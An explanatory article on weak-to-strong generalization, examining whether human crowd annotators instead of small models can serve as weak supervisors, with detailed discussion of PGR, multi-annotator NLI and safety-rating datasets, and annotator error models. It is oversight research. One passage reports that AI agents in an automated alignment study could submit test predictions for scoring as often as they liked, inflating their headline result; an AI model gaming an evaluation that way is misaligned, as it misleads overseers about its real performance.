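# Human annotators instead of small models as weak supervisors for language models

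## Why use people instead of small models as weak supervisors?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model learns a task from the labels of a less capable supervisor and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Interest in it comes from a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way companies train language models. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and further training reinforces the answers they preferred. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which nobody can do reliably for a million lines of intricate code. As models take on such work, some of the human ratings used as labels will be wrong, so it matters whether the model learns the intended task or the raters' mistakes.

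Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) a way to study the problem in the laboratory, using a small language model in place of the human. Researchers have mostly done the same since. The alternative is to get the imperfect labels from people, such as paid online workers or laypeople labeling material that calls for expertise.

### The three-step experiment

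OpenAI released the work in December 2023, and the machine learning conference ICML accepted it for 2024.

1. The researchers split a dataset in half. They take a small pretrained model, meaning one that has so far only learned to predict text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the first half with gold labels, the labels that count as correct. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels the second half, and its predictions are the weak labels, some of them wrong. On the language tasks a weak label is a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes".
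2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training labels.

A separate test set with gold labels then gives a score for each of the three models. Burns and colleagues summarise the scores in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

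PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test items right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 92%. The student has gained 20 of a possible 32 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 20/32, or 0.625. PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

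PGR becomes sensitive to small changes in the student's score when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 90% and the ceiling is 92%, one percentage point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. Small models seldom cause this problem because they score well below the ceiling, but careful adults can score close to it.

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a student can beat its labels because a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task the researchers want. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gave a Bayesian version of this explanation, in which the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's faulty rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. With unlimited training data, however,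 a student that simply fitted the labels would reproduce the supervisor exactly.

The kind of mistake therefore matters a lot. Random errors, such as slips of the finger, can't be predicted from the item, and they average out over many labels. Systematic errors recur on items of a certain kind. If a labeller calls every sentence containing "not" a contradiction, a student can learn that rule as easily as it can learn the task.

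On 22 language datasets, with models from the 2023 GPT-4 family, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. They recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%.

EleutherAI later found an effect in the same direction with open models. The group used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, on 25 datasets that included those of Burns and colleagues. On four of them, all three models scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. PGR was above 0 on the other 21. The methods differed somewhat from the original paper's. The group measured how well each model ranked positive items above negative ones instead of plain accuracy, and its standard training recipe already included a version of the confidence loss, an extra training term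 from the original paper that reinforces the student's own predictions. Attempts to improve on this recipe, such as having the student relabel its training data, mostly brought no consistent gain. The basic effect has therefore held up outside OpenAI with small models as supervisors, but neither set of results involves weak labels from people.

### What a small model is good for

Burns and colleagues gave practical reasons for substituting small models for people. The method works with any pair of models, so researchers can vary the sizes of the supervisor and the student separately and plot the trend without needing the most expensive systems. It also works for any task that has gold labels. Because the supervisor is a model, researchers can run one experiment after another without recruiting, instructing or paying labellers. Burns and colleagues also expected the work to have some near-term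 use, since a method that gets good behaviour out of a strong model with poor supervision saves effort today.

In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a forum post that compares ways of supervising capable models, Ansh says that only the weaker model in an experiment may train on some held-out gold labels, so that it can serve as a proxy for a human. Without this training, a very small model would often do little better than guess. But it also means that the model learned the task from correct answers, and its mistakes are whatever a small network still gets wrong after that. A person usually works from written instructions and what they already know, and may make mistakes because they understand the instructions differently from the researcher who wrote them.

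### Two gaps in the analogy

Burns and colleagues named two ways their set-up differs from humans supervising a superhuman model. They called these disanalogies and thought both could make their results look better than they should.

Burns and colleagues called the first difference "imitation saliency". A future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If it is then trained on human labels, the easiest way to fit them may be to predict the human's answers, errors included, even when it could judge better itself. The students in the 2023 experiments had no similar exposure to the outputs of a small classifier, so copying the supervisor may have been harder for them than it would be for a future model. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the paper to a general audience, acknowledges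 the same problem. Burns and colleagues also had a broader worry that today's weak models and future humans may make different types of errors.

The other disanalogy is "pretraining leakage". The strong models' pretraining text contains examples of people doing the benchmark tasks or similar ones. It very likely includes simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets. The weak labels then only have to elicit an ability already demonstrated in the pretraining data. Human text will not demonstrate superhuman abilities, so they may be harder to elicit.

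Burns and colleagues partially checked for leakage with an experiment in computer vision. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on their test, to label images for a student built on DINO, a family of vision models pretrained without class labels. The best student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Label leakage cannot explain that gain. But this single image experiment, in which the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of the DINO features, gives little indication of how much leakage inflates the language results.

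Using human supervisors addresses the imitation saliency gap but not the leakage gap. A language model has read a great deal of text containing human mistakes, so a student trained on human labels can easily learn to imitate its supervisors' errors. Leakage remains because the answers to SciQ questions are in the pretraining data no matter who labels the questions.

The paper suggests using people in two places. A footnote to the description of the method gives labels from third-grade humans, children of eight or nine, as an example of another source of weak supervision that future work could test. The list of future work also proposes checking that the disanalogies are not severe, for example by seeing whether results are "qualitatively similar" when third-graders supervise the strongest models of the day. Human labels would then help test whether the small-model experiments support the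 conclusions people hope to draw from them.

The paper does not define "qualitatively similar". A reasonable reading is that students should still beat their supervisors, PGR should change with student size in the same way, and the same training methods should help. It would be unreasonable to expect equal PGR values, since a child and a small model will rarely have the same accuracy.

### Where human labels come from

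Children make sense as weak labellers because the gold labels often come from adults. Language datasets commonly get these labels from crowdworkers, who do short tasks for small payments through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The usual weak-to-strong experiment therefore often already uses human judgement as the standard of correctness. The clearest example is the reward-modelling data in the OpenAI paper, where the gold label is whichever of two answers a human labeller preferred.

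Natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, is an example of how annotators produce labels. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs built with the help of some 2,500 crowdworkers. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails that some men are playing a sport. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing the first worker's, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label.

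All five workers agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and 2% had no majority. A single worker's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each vote also counts towards the gold label. Even so, an average SNLI worker used as a weak supervisor would probably fall not much more than 11 points short of a perfect ceiling, which is close to the awkward case for PGR described above. Burns and colleagues had a much wider gap in mind, which they compared to the one between a third-grade supervisor and a twelfth-grade student.

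Most datasets publish only the winning label. A multi-annotator dataset keeps each annotator's label for every item, so researchers can see the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) went further than most in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gathering 100 crowdworker labels for each of 4,645 items. For the items from SNLI and MNLI, a similar collection, they picked cases where only three of the original five labels had agreed.

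One of these items describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence says she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators called this an entailment, so that became the gold label. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral, since she may have had nothing playing, and 7 chose entailment. The majority label changed for about a quarter of the SNLI items in the new dataset, but those items were chosen because they were contested, and the changed ones make up under 4% of the SNLI development set they were drawn from. The headphones example is a little awkward for weak-to-strong experiments, because a student that answered "neutral" would have been marked wrong in 2015 and right in 2020.

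### Small models were still the default in 2026

Even so, the field still mostly uses models as weak supervisors. In a typical example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a student learning from an ensemble of "weak annotators", but these annotators are models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) lists domain experts among the possible sources of weak labels, but the experimental methods it reviews combine or choose between several weak models.

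The most prominent recent example is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can do alignment research on their own. The agents were asked to raise PGR, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student. Anthropic explained that the weak model "stands in for humans". Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. When the team tried the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

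The 0.97 needs some care. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same study, that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test set more like a practice set. The study does clearly show why small models remain popular. The team picked this pair partly because a training run took less than two hours, and a panel of third-graders could not keep up with that pace.

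Cost is a weaker argument than it looks, however, because once a multi-annotator dataset exists, anyone can train any number of students on it. But some methods need more than stored labels. One of the methods that Wen and colleagues tuned trains the student to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge better, which requires a teacher who is still available to read them. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes an item, to predict which of its labels are correct. Crowdworkers' data has no hidden states, only a label, perhaps a time stamp, and in a multi-annotator dataset, other people's answers to the same question.

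## How is a many-annotator dataset turned into a weak supervisor?

To use stored human labels in a weak-to-strong experiment, a researcher must choose which votes become the weak labels and where the gold labels come from. Choosing the gold labels is harder. If they are the crowd's most common answers, a student trained on single votes can reach a high PGR by averaging out individual annotators' mistakes, without being more accurate than the crowd.

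### The datasets

One of the five labels on a validated SNLI pair differs from the rest because it comes from the worker who wrote the second sentence to fit that label. The other four come from workers who judged the finished pair. Bowman and colleagues caught some of these workers guessing at random in an early batch and afterwards used only about 30 trusted workers. Most of the 550,000 training pairs have only the writer's label, which agreed with the gold label on 91.2% of the pairs that others checked.

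In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI (also called MNLI), a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs. They collected it in much the same way as SNLI, but from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. The 40,000 development and test pairs have five labels each, while the 393,000 training pairs have only one. An individual label matches the gold label 88.7% of the time, almost the same as in SNLI, even though the sentences are longer and more varied.

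Nie and colleagues' ChaosNLI dataset has 100 labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs, 1,599 MultiNLI pairs and 1,532 items from a different task. The new majority label differed from the old one on 32% of the MultiNLI pairs, an even higher share than on the SNLI pairs.

The ChaosNLI annotators were not especially weak. They first had to get five easy examples right, and about 40% of attempts at this test failed. After that, one item in ten was a hidden check with an agreed answer. Anyone who got a check wrong saw the correct label, and the system blocked people whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%. The average annotator eventually got about 92% of the checks right.

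In the later paper *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) checked 100 of the MultiNLI items for labels that would be wrong on almost any reading. Only four items had more than ten such labels out of their hundred, and none had more than 16. In one item, the first sentence mentions a "tomb guardian" and the second a "tomb garden", and the tenth of annotators who chose entailment had probably misread the pair. By this test, most of the disagreement in ChaosNLI isn't error, so the dataset is better for studying disagreement than for studying bad supervision.

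For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply and asked raters to judge the last reply on a long list of criteria. If a rater answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation or similar problems, that rater's overall judgment counted as "unsafe". DICES-990 has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data to test how well language models simulate people's answers, reports an average of 72 responses per conversation, probably because it includes some of the 13 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped for poor work. The smaller DICES-350 has a different pool of American raters and also includes labels from safety experts.

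| Dataset | Items with several labels | Labels per item | Usual gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | about 57,000 | 5 | majority of the 5 |
| MultiNLI | 40,000 | 5 | majority of the 5 |
| ChaosNLI (SNLI and MultiNLI items) | 3,113 | 100 | most common of the 100 |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 60–70 | none |
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123, or 104 after quality checks | safety experts |

### Ways to draw a weak label

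The simplest weak label is one vote chosen at random. ChaosNLI stores only the number of annotators who chose each label, but these counts are enough to draw one. Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, expand each item's counts into a list of 100 votes, shuffle the list and take the first *k*. With *k* = 1, each item in effect gets its label from a different person, and a new shuffle produces a new set of weak labels.

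One real annotator is a different sort of supervisor, because their habits affect all their labels. Someone who is relaxed about insults, for example, will be relaxed about them in every conversation. Picking out one person's labels requires an identifier for each rater, which DICES has and ChaosNLI lacks. Every rater in DICES-350 judged all 350 conversations, so any of its roughly one hundred raters could serve as a supervisor for the full dataset. In DICES-990, the average rater judged a little over 400 of the 990 conversations.

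A researcher who wants a weaker supervisor could use only the least accurate annotators. Their accuracy should be measured on a separate set of items, since otherwise the selection will partly pick people who were unlucky on the items used to train the student. It also matters why they score badly. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from DICES-350 for signs such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Random clicking gives a student nothing to learn, and a constant answer teaches it a fixed bias. Neither is much like the mistakes of a person who tries hard at a task that is too difficult. If accuracy means agreement with the majority, the worst raters may just hold a minority opinion.

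The remaining options combine votes. The majority of *k* votes gives a hard label, a single answer such as "neutral". The full label distribution gives a soft label, such as 62% entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction.

Taking a majority can help a lot. Suppose an item has two possible answers and 70% of annotators would get it right. One random vote is right 70% of the time. A majority of five is right if at least three of the five are:

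10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

So a majority vote of five annotators raises the accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. But if only 30% of annotators would get the item right, the vote lowers the accuracy from 30% to 16.3%.

| Votes behind the label | 70% of annotators right | 30% of annotators right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 25 | about 98% | about 2% |

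The average accuracy of a dataset's annotators is not enough to tell which column applies. Suppose single votes are right 70% of the time. If 70% of people are right on each item, the majority vote of enough people will be right on nearly every item. But if everyone is right on the same 70% of items and wrong on the rest, the majority vote of a thousand people will still be right on only 70%.

### What a student learns from single votes

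Even with one vote per item, training does much of this averaging by itself. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each item, this loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the training label, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. Suppose a share *h*ⱼ of annotators would choose label *j*, and the student gives that label probability *p*ⱼ. If the training label comes from a random annotator, the expected loss on the item is

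−Σ *h*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ = −Σ *h*ⱼ log *h*ⱼ + Σ *h*ⱼ log(*h*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ)

The first sum on the right depends only on the annotators. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when *p*ⱼ equals *h*ⱼ for every label and positive otherwise. The student's expected loss is therefore lowest when it predicts the label distribution, as Zhou and colleagues prove in an appendix. If annotators split 70/30 on an item, the expected loss is 0.61 when the student gives the majority answer a probability of 0.7, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 1.39 when it gives 0.99.

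This is an ideal, because a real student sees only one vote per item and must average over items it treats as similar. Models trained on single labels also tend to be overconfident. On one MultiNLI pair, annotators split 58% entailment, 30% neutral and 12% contradiction, but the baseline model of Zhou and colleagues gave 99.7% to neutral. Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, though, so a student can get the percentages badly wrong and still pick the annotators' most common label on most items.

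A high PGR can be misleading when the gold label is also the annotators' most common answer. If 70% of annotators are right on every item and the student is trained on single votes, the weak supervisor scores 70%. A student that has learned the label distribution gives the most common answer every time and scores 100%. If the ceiling is also 100%, PGR is 1. The student is better than a single annotator, which may be useful, but it has no knowledge that the annotators lacked as a group, because counting their votes would give the same answers.

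Now suppose 70% of annotators share a misconception, and the gold label comes from an expert who doesn't. A single vote is right 30% of the time. The student that learns the label distribution repeats the misconception on every item and scores 0, so its PGR is (0 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about −0.43. More votes per item would make the labels worse. To get these items right, the student has to contradict its training labels using something it learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues designed their experiments to detect this.

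Real datasets will contain both kinds of item. If four-fifths of the items are like the first and one-fifth are like the second, a single vote is right 62% of the time. A student that always gives the crowd's most common answer is right 80% of the time, so its PGR is 18/38, or 0.47, even when scored against expert labels. Expert gold labels are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the experimenter also needs to report how often the crowd's most common answer is right. A student has outdone the crowd, rather than just its individual members, only if it beats that number, which is 80% in this example.

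### Which gold labels make a real test

The strong ceiling is usually a model trained on human-annotated data, as in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). But when people are the weak supervisors, the gold labels must come from another source.

In DICES-350, one safety expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A student that learned the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore agree with the experts 66% of the time. Adding raters from the same pool wouldn't close this gap, because most of the disagreements are in the same direction.

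It is less clear that the crowd is wrong. The experts write the guidelines for raters, and Aroyo and colleagues prefer to treat differences between raters as diversity instead of bias. The experts' label is a good standard for whether a reply breaks the rules they apply, but a weaker one for whether the reply is unsafe in general.

Changing the gold label can reverse which student looks better. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, trained one model on MultiNLI pairs with a single label each. For a second model, they replaced 5,000 of those pairs with 500 ChaosNLI items with ten labels each, which kept the total number of labels the same. They tested both models on 500 other ChaosNLI items from MultiNLI. The single-label model scored higher against the old five-vote gold labels (67.0% to 64.6%) but lower against the new 100-vote labels (60.4% to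 69.1%). The new labels are less noisy, but the second model had also trained on labels from the same annotation project, so some of its advantage may come from learning how those annotators approached the task.

The gold label should at least stay fixed while the weak labels change. Kadasi and Singh fine-tuned models on one to 100 votes per item, and the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI rose from 64.7% with one vote to 75.0% with 100. But they built the test labels from the same number of votes as the training labels. If annotators split 70/30 on every item, a student that always picks the more popular label would score 70% against single votes and close to 100% against the majority vote of 100 annotators. An unknown part of the ten-point gain therefore comes from cleaner test labels. This design suited their aim of simulating what happens as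 a whole dataset grows, but it would make PGR hard to interpret.

Another precaution is to reserve some annotators' votes for testing. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, repeated an analysis of ChaosNLI with 80 annotators' votes for training and the other 20 for evaluation, and the conclusions held. This stops the same votes from serving as both weak and gold labels, but it doesn't address misconceptions that both groups share.

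Crowd gold labels are also a little unstable. Nie and colleagues had a new group of annotators label 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI, with 100 labels per item. The new group's most common label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MultiNLI items. On close items, even 100 votes don't reliably determine which label the crowd prefers, so a student can be marked wrong for choosing a label that got 48% of the votes when the other got 52%.

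A real test therefore needs gold labels that depend on something other than how many annotators agreed. Experts can provide these labels if they know things the annotators don't. Checkable facts are better where they exist. For example, whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how many laypeople thought it looked fine. For tasks with neither, researchers can use adjudication, in which people settle disputed items after reviewing them with more time, the reasons on each side and perhaps a reference book. If the adjudicators have only what the first annotators had, adjudication amounts to another round of voting.

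NLI is an awkward task by this standard because its labels depend partly on convention. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another that puts the sinking in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if they describe the same event, and the second is neutral if they don't. Bowman and colleagues settled such cases by tying both sentences to one photograph. An adjudicator with a written rule could label every pair consistently, but an annotator who had never seen the rule would then be "wrong" for reasons unrelated to ability. If the student hadn't seen the rule either, there would be little reason to expect it to recover the official answer.

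### Making the comparison with a small model fair

With a suitable gold label, researchers can measure what a student learns from human labels. To tell whether it learns something different from a small model's labels, they need the two sets of weak labels to be similar in most respects other than their source.

The human annotators and the small model should label the same items. ChaosNLI consists of pairs that had already divided annotators, so a random sample of MultiNLI would be much easier for the small model to label. The small model's training labels should come from the same source as the test's gold labels. If it were trained on SNLI's crowd labels, it would learn some of the crowd's misconceptions, and the experiment would be comparing the crowd with a model trained to imitate it.

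The supervisors should also be about equally accurate on those items, since PGR depends on the supervisor's accuracy. Experimenters can adjust a small model's accuracy by changing its size or amount of training, and the human labels' accuracy by changing the number of votes. Flipping some labels at random would be quicker, but it would add random errors to one supervisor's labels when the purpose is to compare the types of error each supervisor makes.

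The number of labels is trickier because human judgements can be spent on more items or on more votes per item. Five people's votes on an item are separate judgements, whereas a small classifier asked five times normally gives the same answer each time. The cleanest comparison uses one human vote and one model label per item, with the same number of items. If the human labels are majority votes, researchers should report how many votes they are based on. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Zhang, Gong and Choi, shows that the choice between more items and more votes can change results when labels are scarce. Keeping the total at 15,000 labels, the researchers replaced some single-label SNLI pairs with fewer pairs that had ten labels each. Accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.4% on the old gold labels and rose from 65.6% to 67.4% on the new ones.

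The crowd's labels should have the same format as the small model's. Small models in weak-to-strong experiments often supply probabilities. A crowd's label distribution looks similar, but a 0.7 in it means that seven in ten people chose the answer, whereas a 0.7 from a model is the model's confidence. With five votes, the crowd's figure can only be a multiple of 0.2. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), a weak-to-strong study with image models, ran its experiments with both hard labels and soft outputs, because a large model may gain something just from learning a smaller model's probabilities.

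Kohli's results suggest that label format matters less for accuracy than for other measures. Models trained on ChaosNLI's majority labels got 76.9% of test items right and those trained on the full distributions got 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the models trained on distributions were much better at identifying which items people disagree about, with the correlation between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement rising from 0.49 to 0.64. An experiment that reports only PGR on accuracy could miss this, so it would be sensible to train both students on hard labels first and then repeat the comparison with soft ones.

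### How many test items are enough?

Kohli divided the 3,113 NLI items of ChaosNLI into 2,179 for training, 467 for validation and 467 for testing. This is a natural way to split the data, but it leaves a small test set. For a student with 80% accuracy, the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between random samples of test items, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 467) ≈ 0.0185

or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 3.6 points each way. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 65% and the ceiling is 85%. The student's PGR is 0.75, but dividing 3.6 points by the 20-point gap gives an uncertainty of about 0.18 either way, so the true value could easily be 0.57 or 0.93. And this treats the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores as exact, when they come from the same 467 items.

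With SNLI's gap of about 11 points between single votes and a perfect ceiling, the uncertainty would be about 0.33. Repeating the training with different random seeds, as Kohli did five times, shows how much training varies but doesn't add test items.

Comparing a human-supervised student with a model-supervised one is slightly easier if both are tested on the same items, since they will get many of them right together. If exactly one student is correct on 10% of the 467 items, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.9 points, or 0.14 of PGR with a 20-point gap. A large effect of supervisor type would be detectable, but a PGR difference of 0.1 would not.

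SNLI's test set has 10,000 items, which would reduce the uncertainty for a single student to about 0.04 with the same 20-point gap, but each gold label is the majority of five crowd votes. DICES-350 has expert labels, but the uncertainty would be about 0.21 even if all 350 conversations went into the test set, leaving none for training.

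## How do human annotators' errors differ from a small model's?

A crowd and a small model that each label 80% of items correctly may still be wrong on different items, or give different wrong answers on the same items. Their mistakes may also have different causes, which affects whether asking again, or asking more labellers, would fix them.

### Why people give unexpected labels

Some wrong labels are slips, where annotators know the answer but click the wrong button or read too fast. The average ChaosNLI worker missed about 8% of hidden checks, which gives a rough idea of how common slips are. Nie and colleagues built those checks from items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed, so a miss is very unlikely to be a difference of interpretation. Unscreened workers probably slip more often.

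Other causes are more persistent, and human label variation isn't error. For example, when 100 annotators read that a person "is gliding with a huge parachute", 50 thought it followed that the person was falling to safety and 50 chose "neutral".

| Cause | Example | Do more annotators help? | Term in the model below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | clicking "neutral" by accident | yes | σ |
| Misread instructions | taking "neutral" to mean "unlikely" | yes, unless the wording misleads most people | ρ or β |
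| Missing knowledge | guessing at a medical claim | yes, if enough of them know | ρ or β |
| Shared misconception | believing a popular myth | no | β |
| Personal leaning | being strict about insults | yes, if people lean in different directions | ρ |
| Human label variation | the parachute item | there may be nothing to fix | δ |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put causes like these into a statistical model borrowed from survey research and psychological testing. When annotator *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*, the annotator has an underlying tendency to give the correct label:

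Y\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the item's true label, βⱼ for how hard the item is for everyone, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting habits and abilities, and σᵢⱼₜ for passing influences such as tiredness. An S-shaped function then converts Y\* into a probability. For tasks with several defensible answers, μⱼ becomes μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable reading of that item.

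The table's last column is only a rough match because the model accounts for whether a label is wrong, but not which wrong label someone chose. Suppose 70% of annotators get an item wrong. They might all give the same answer because of a misconception, or they might be guessing and split between two wrong answers. The item would get the same β in either case, although only the misconception gives a student a consistent wrong answer to learn.

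### Separating errors from defensible readings

To estimate any of these terms, researchers need to know which unusual labels are mistakes. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked the annotators themselves. Three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author labelled 500 of the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for an item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had proposed it still approved of their own explanation.

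The annotators proposed 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. The paper also reports that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, but 129 errors can affect at most 129 items, so that count must use a looser definition. Neutral labels had the lowest error rate, at about 6%, compared with 20% for entailments and 25% for contradictions.

In one item, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" in the first sentence, and the second sentence is the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, but rejected that explanation in the second round. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The neutral label was kept, since the text gives only the low end of the price.

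After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the errors, items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained, partly because they had sampled contested items from ChaosNLI. The 14.7% rate comes from four careful people with relevant training, and a crowd's rate could be quite different. The method also finds only mistakes that annotators can recognise on a second look. Someone who holds a misconception will usually approve of their own explanation again.

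A label's unpopularity was a weak sign of error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, then measured how well the ranking put errors at the top. It scored 32.5 on average precision, where 100 is perfect and a random order gets 14.7. Ranking labels by how many approvals their explanations got from the other annotators scored 46.5. A researcher who deletes minority labels to clean a dataset will therefore also remove many defensible readings.

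Chew and colleagues fitted their model to the same data using two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, they estimated that a typical annotator is wrong on a typical item about 18% of the time. This rises to about 32% on an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. When they counted an error only if annotators rejected their own explanation, the error rate varied little between items but a lot between annotators. The typical rate was 7%, rising to 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items, even though they departed from the consensus most often on those items.

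Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. But there were only four annotators, so the evidence for how much people vary is weak, and one very self-critical person could account for much of the effect.

### What is different about a small model?

In the formula, a fine-tuned classifier is a single annotator with no random variation (σ), so it makes the same errors on every run. But a person who mislabels an item through carelessness will probably get it right on a second attempt.

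This holds less well for models that generate labels from written instructions. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, gave four models the same 640 items with four differently worded prompts. They measured the consistency of each model's answers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.71 and PaLM 2 scored 0.75, but Mistral (7 billion parameters) scored 0.46 and Llama 3 (8 billion) scored 0.22. Rewording the prompt affected these smaller models' labels roughly as much as a bad day affects a human annotator's.

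A small classifier retrained from a different random start would probably repeat many of its errors, and there is some indirect evidence for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, having the same architecture raised the chance that they had picked the same wrong answer by about eight percentage points.

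Limited capacity is the best-supported explanation for small models' errors. The ChaosNLI study tested three models from 2018 and 2019 in two sizes, and the larger version of each was more accurate on every part of the data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares people and models more directly, using yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, with 100 texts per task. Its three authors, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled every text using the same written instructions.

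When one task's vague instructions were replaced with a longer version that had clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between the three annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Most recent models improved too, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse. The longer instructions cleared up people's misunderstandings but gave the smallest models more to keep track of. This is only one task, however, and a supervisor fine-tuned on gold labels doesn't have to follow long instructions.

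Small models may also rely on surface cues, such as treating a pair of sentences with many words in common as an entailment. This is plausible, but people might do the same, so it is conjecture that the two differ here. Chew and colleagues checked whether word overlap, sentence length, shared names or a negation in only one of the sentences predicted when the VariErr annotators departed from consensus. Only negation did, raising the odds of an error by about 22%, and that effect disappeared once they accounted for ambiguity. Running the same regression on a small model's errors would show whether it differs from people in this respect.

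### Do people and models struggle with the same items?

In 2020, Nie and colleagues sorted the ChaosNLI items by how much the 100 annotators agreed and tested BERT, RoBERTa and other leading models of the time. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Their shared mistakes were mostly on items the annotators disagreed on.

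Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since the majority label is unreliable on closely split items. The result shows that people disagree and models err on the same items, but it doesn't show that people and models share misconceptions.

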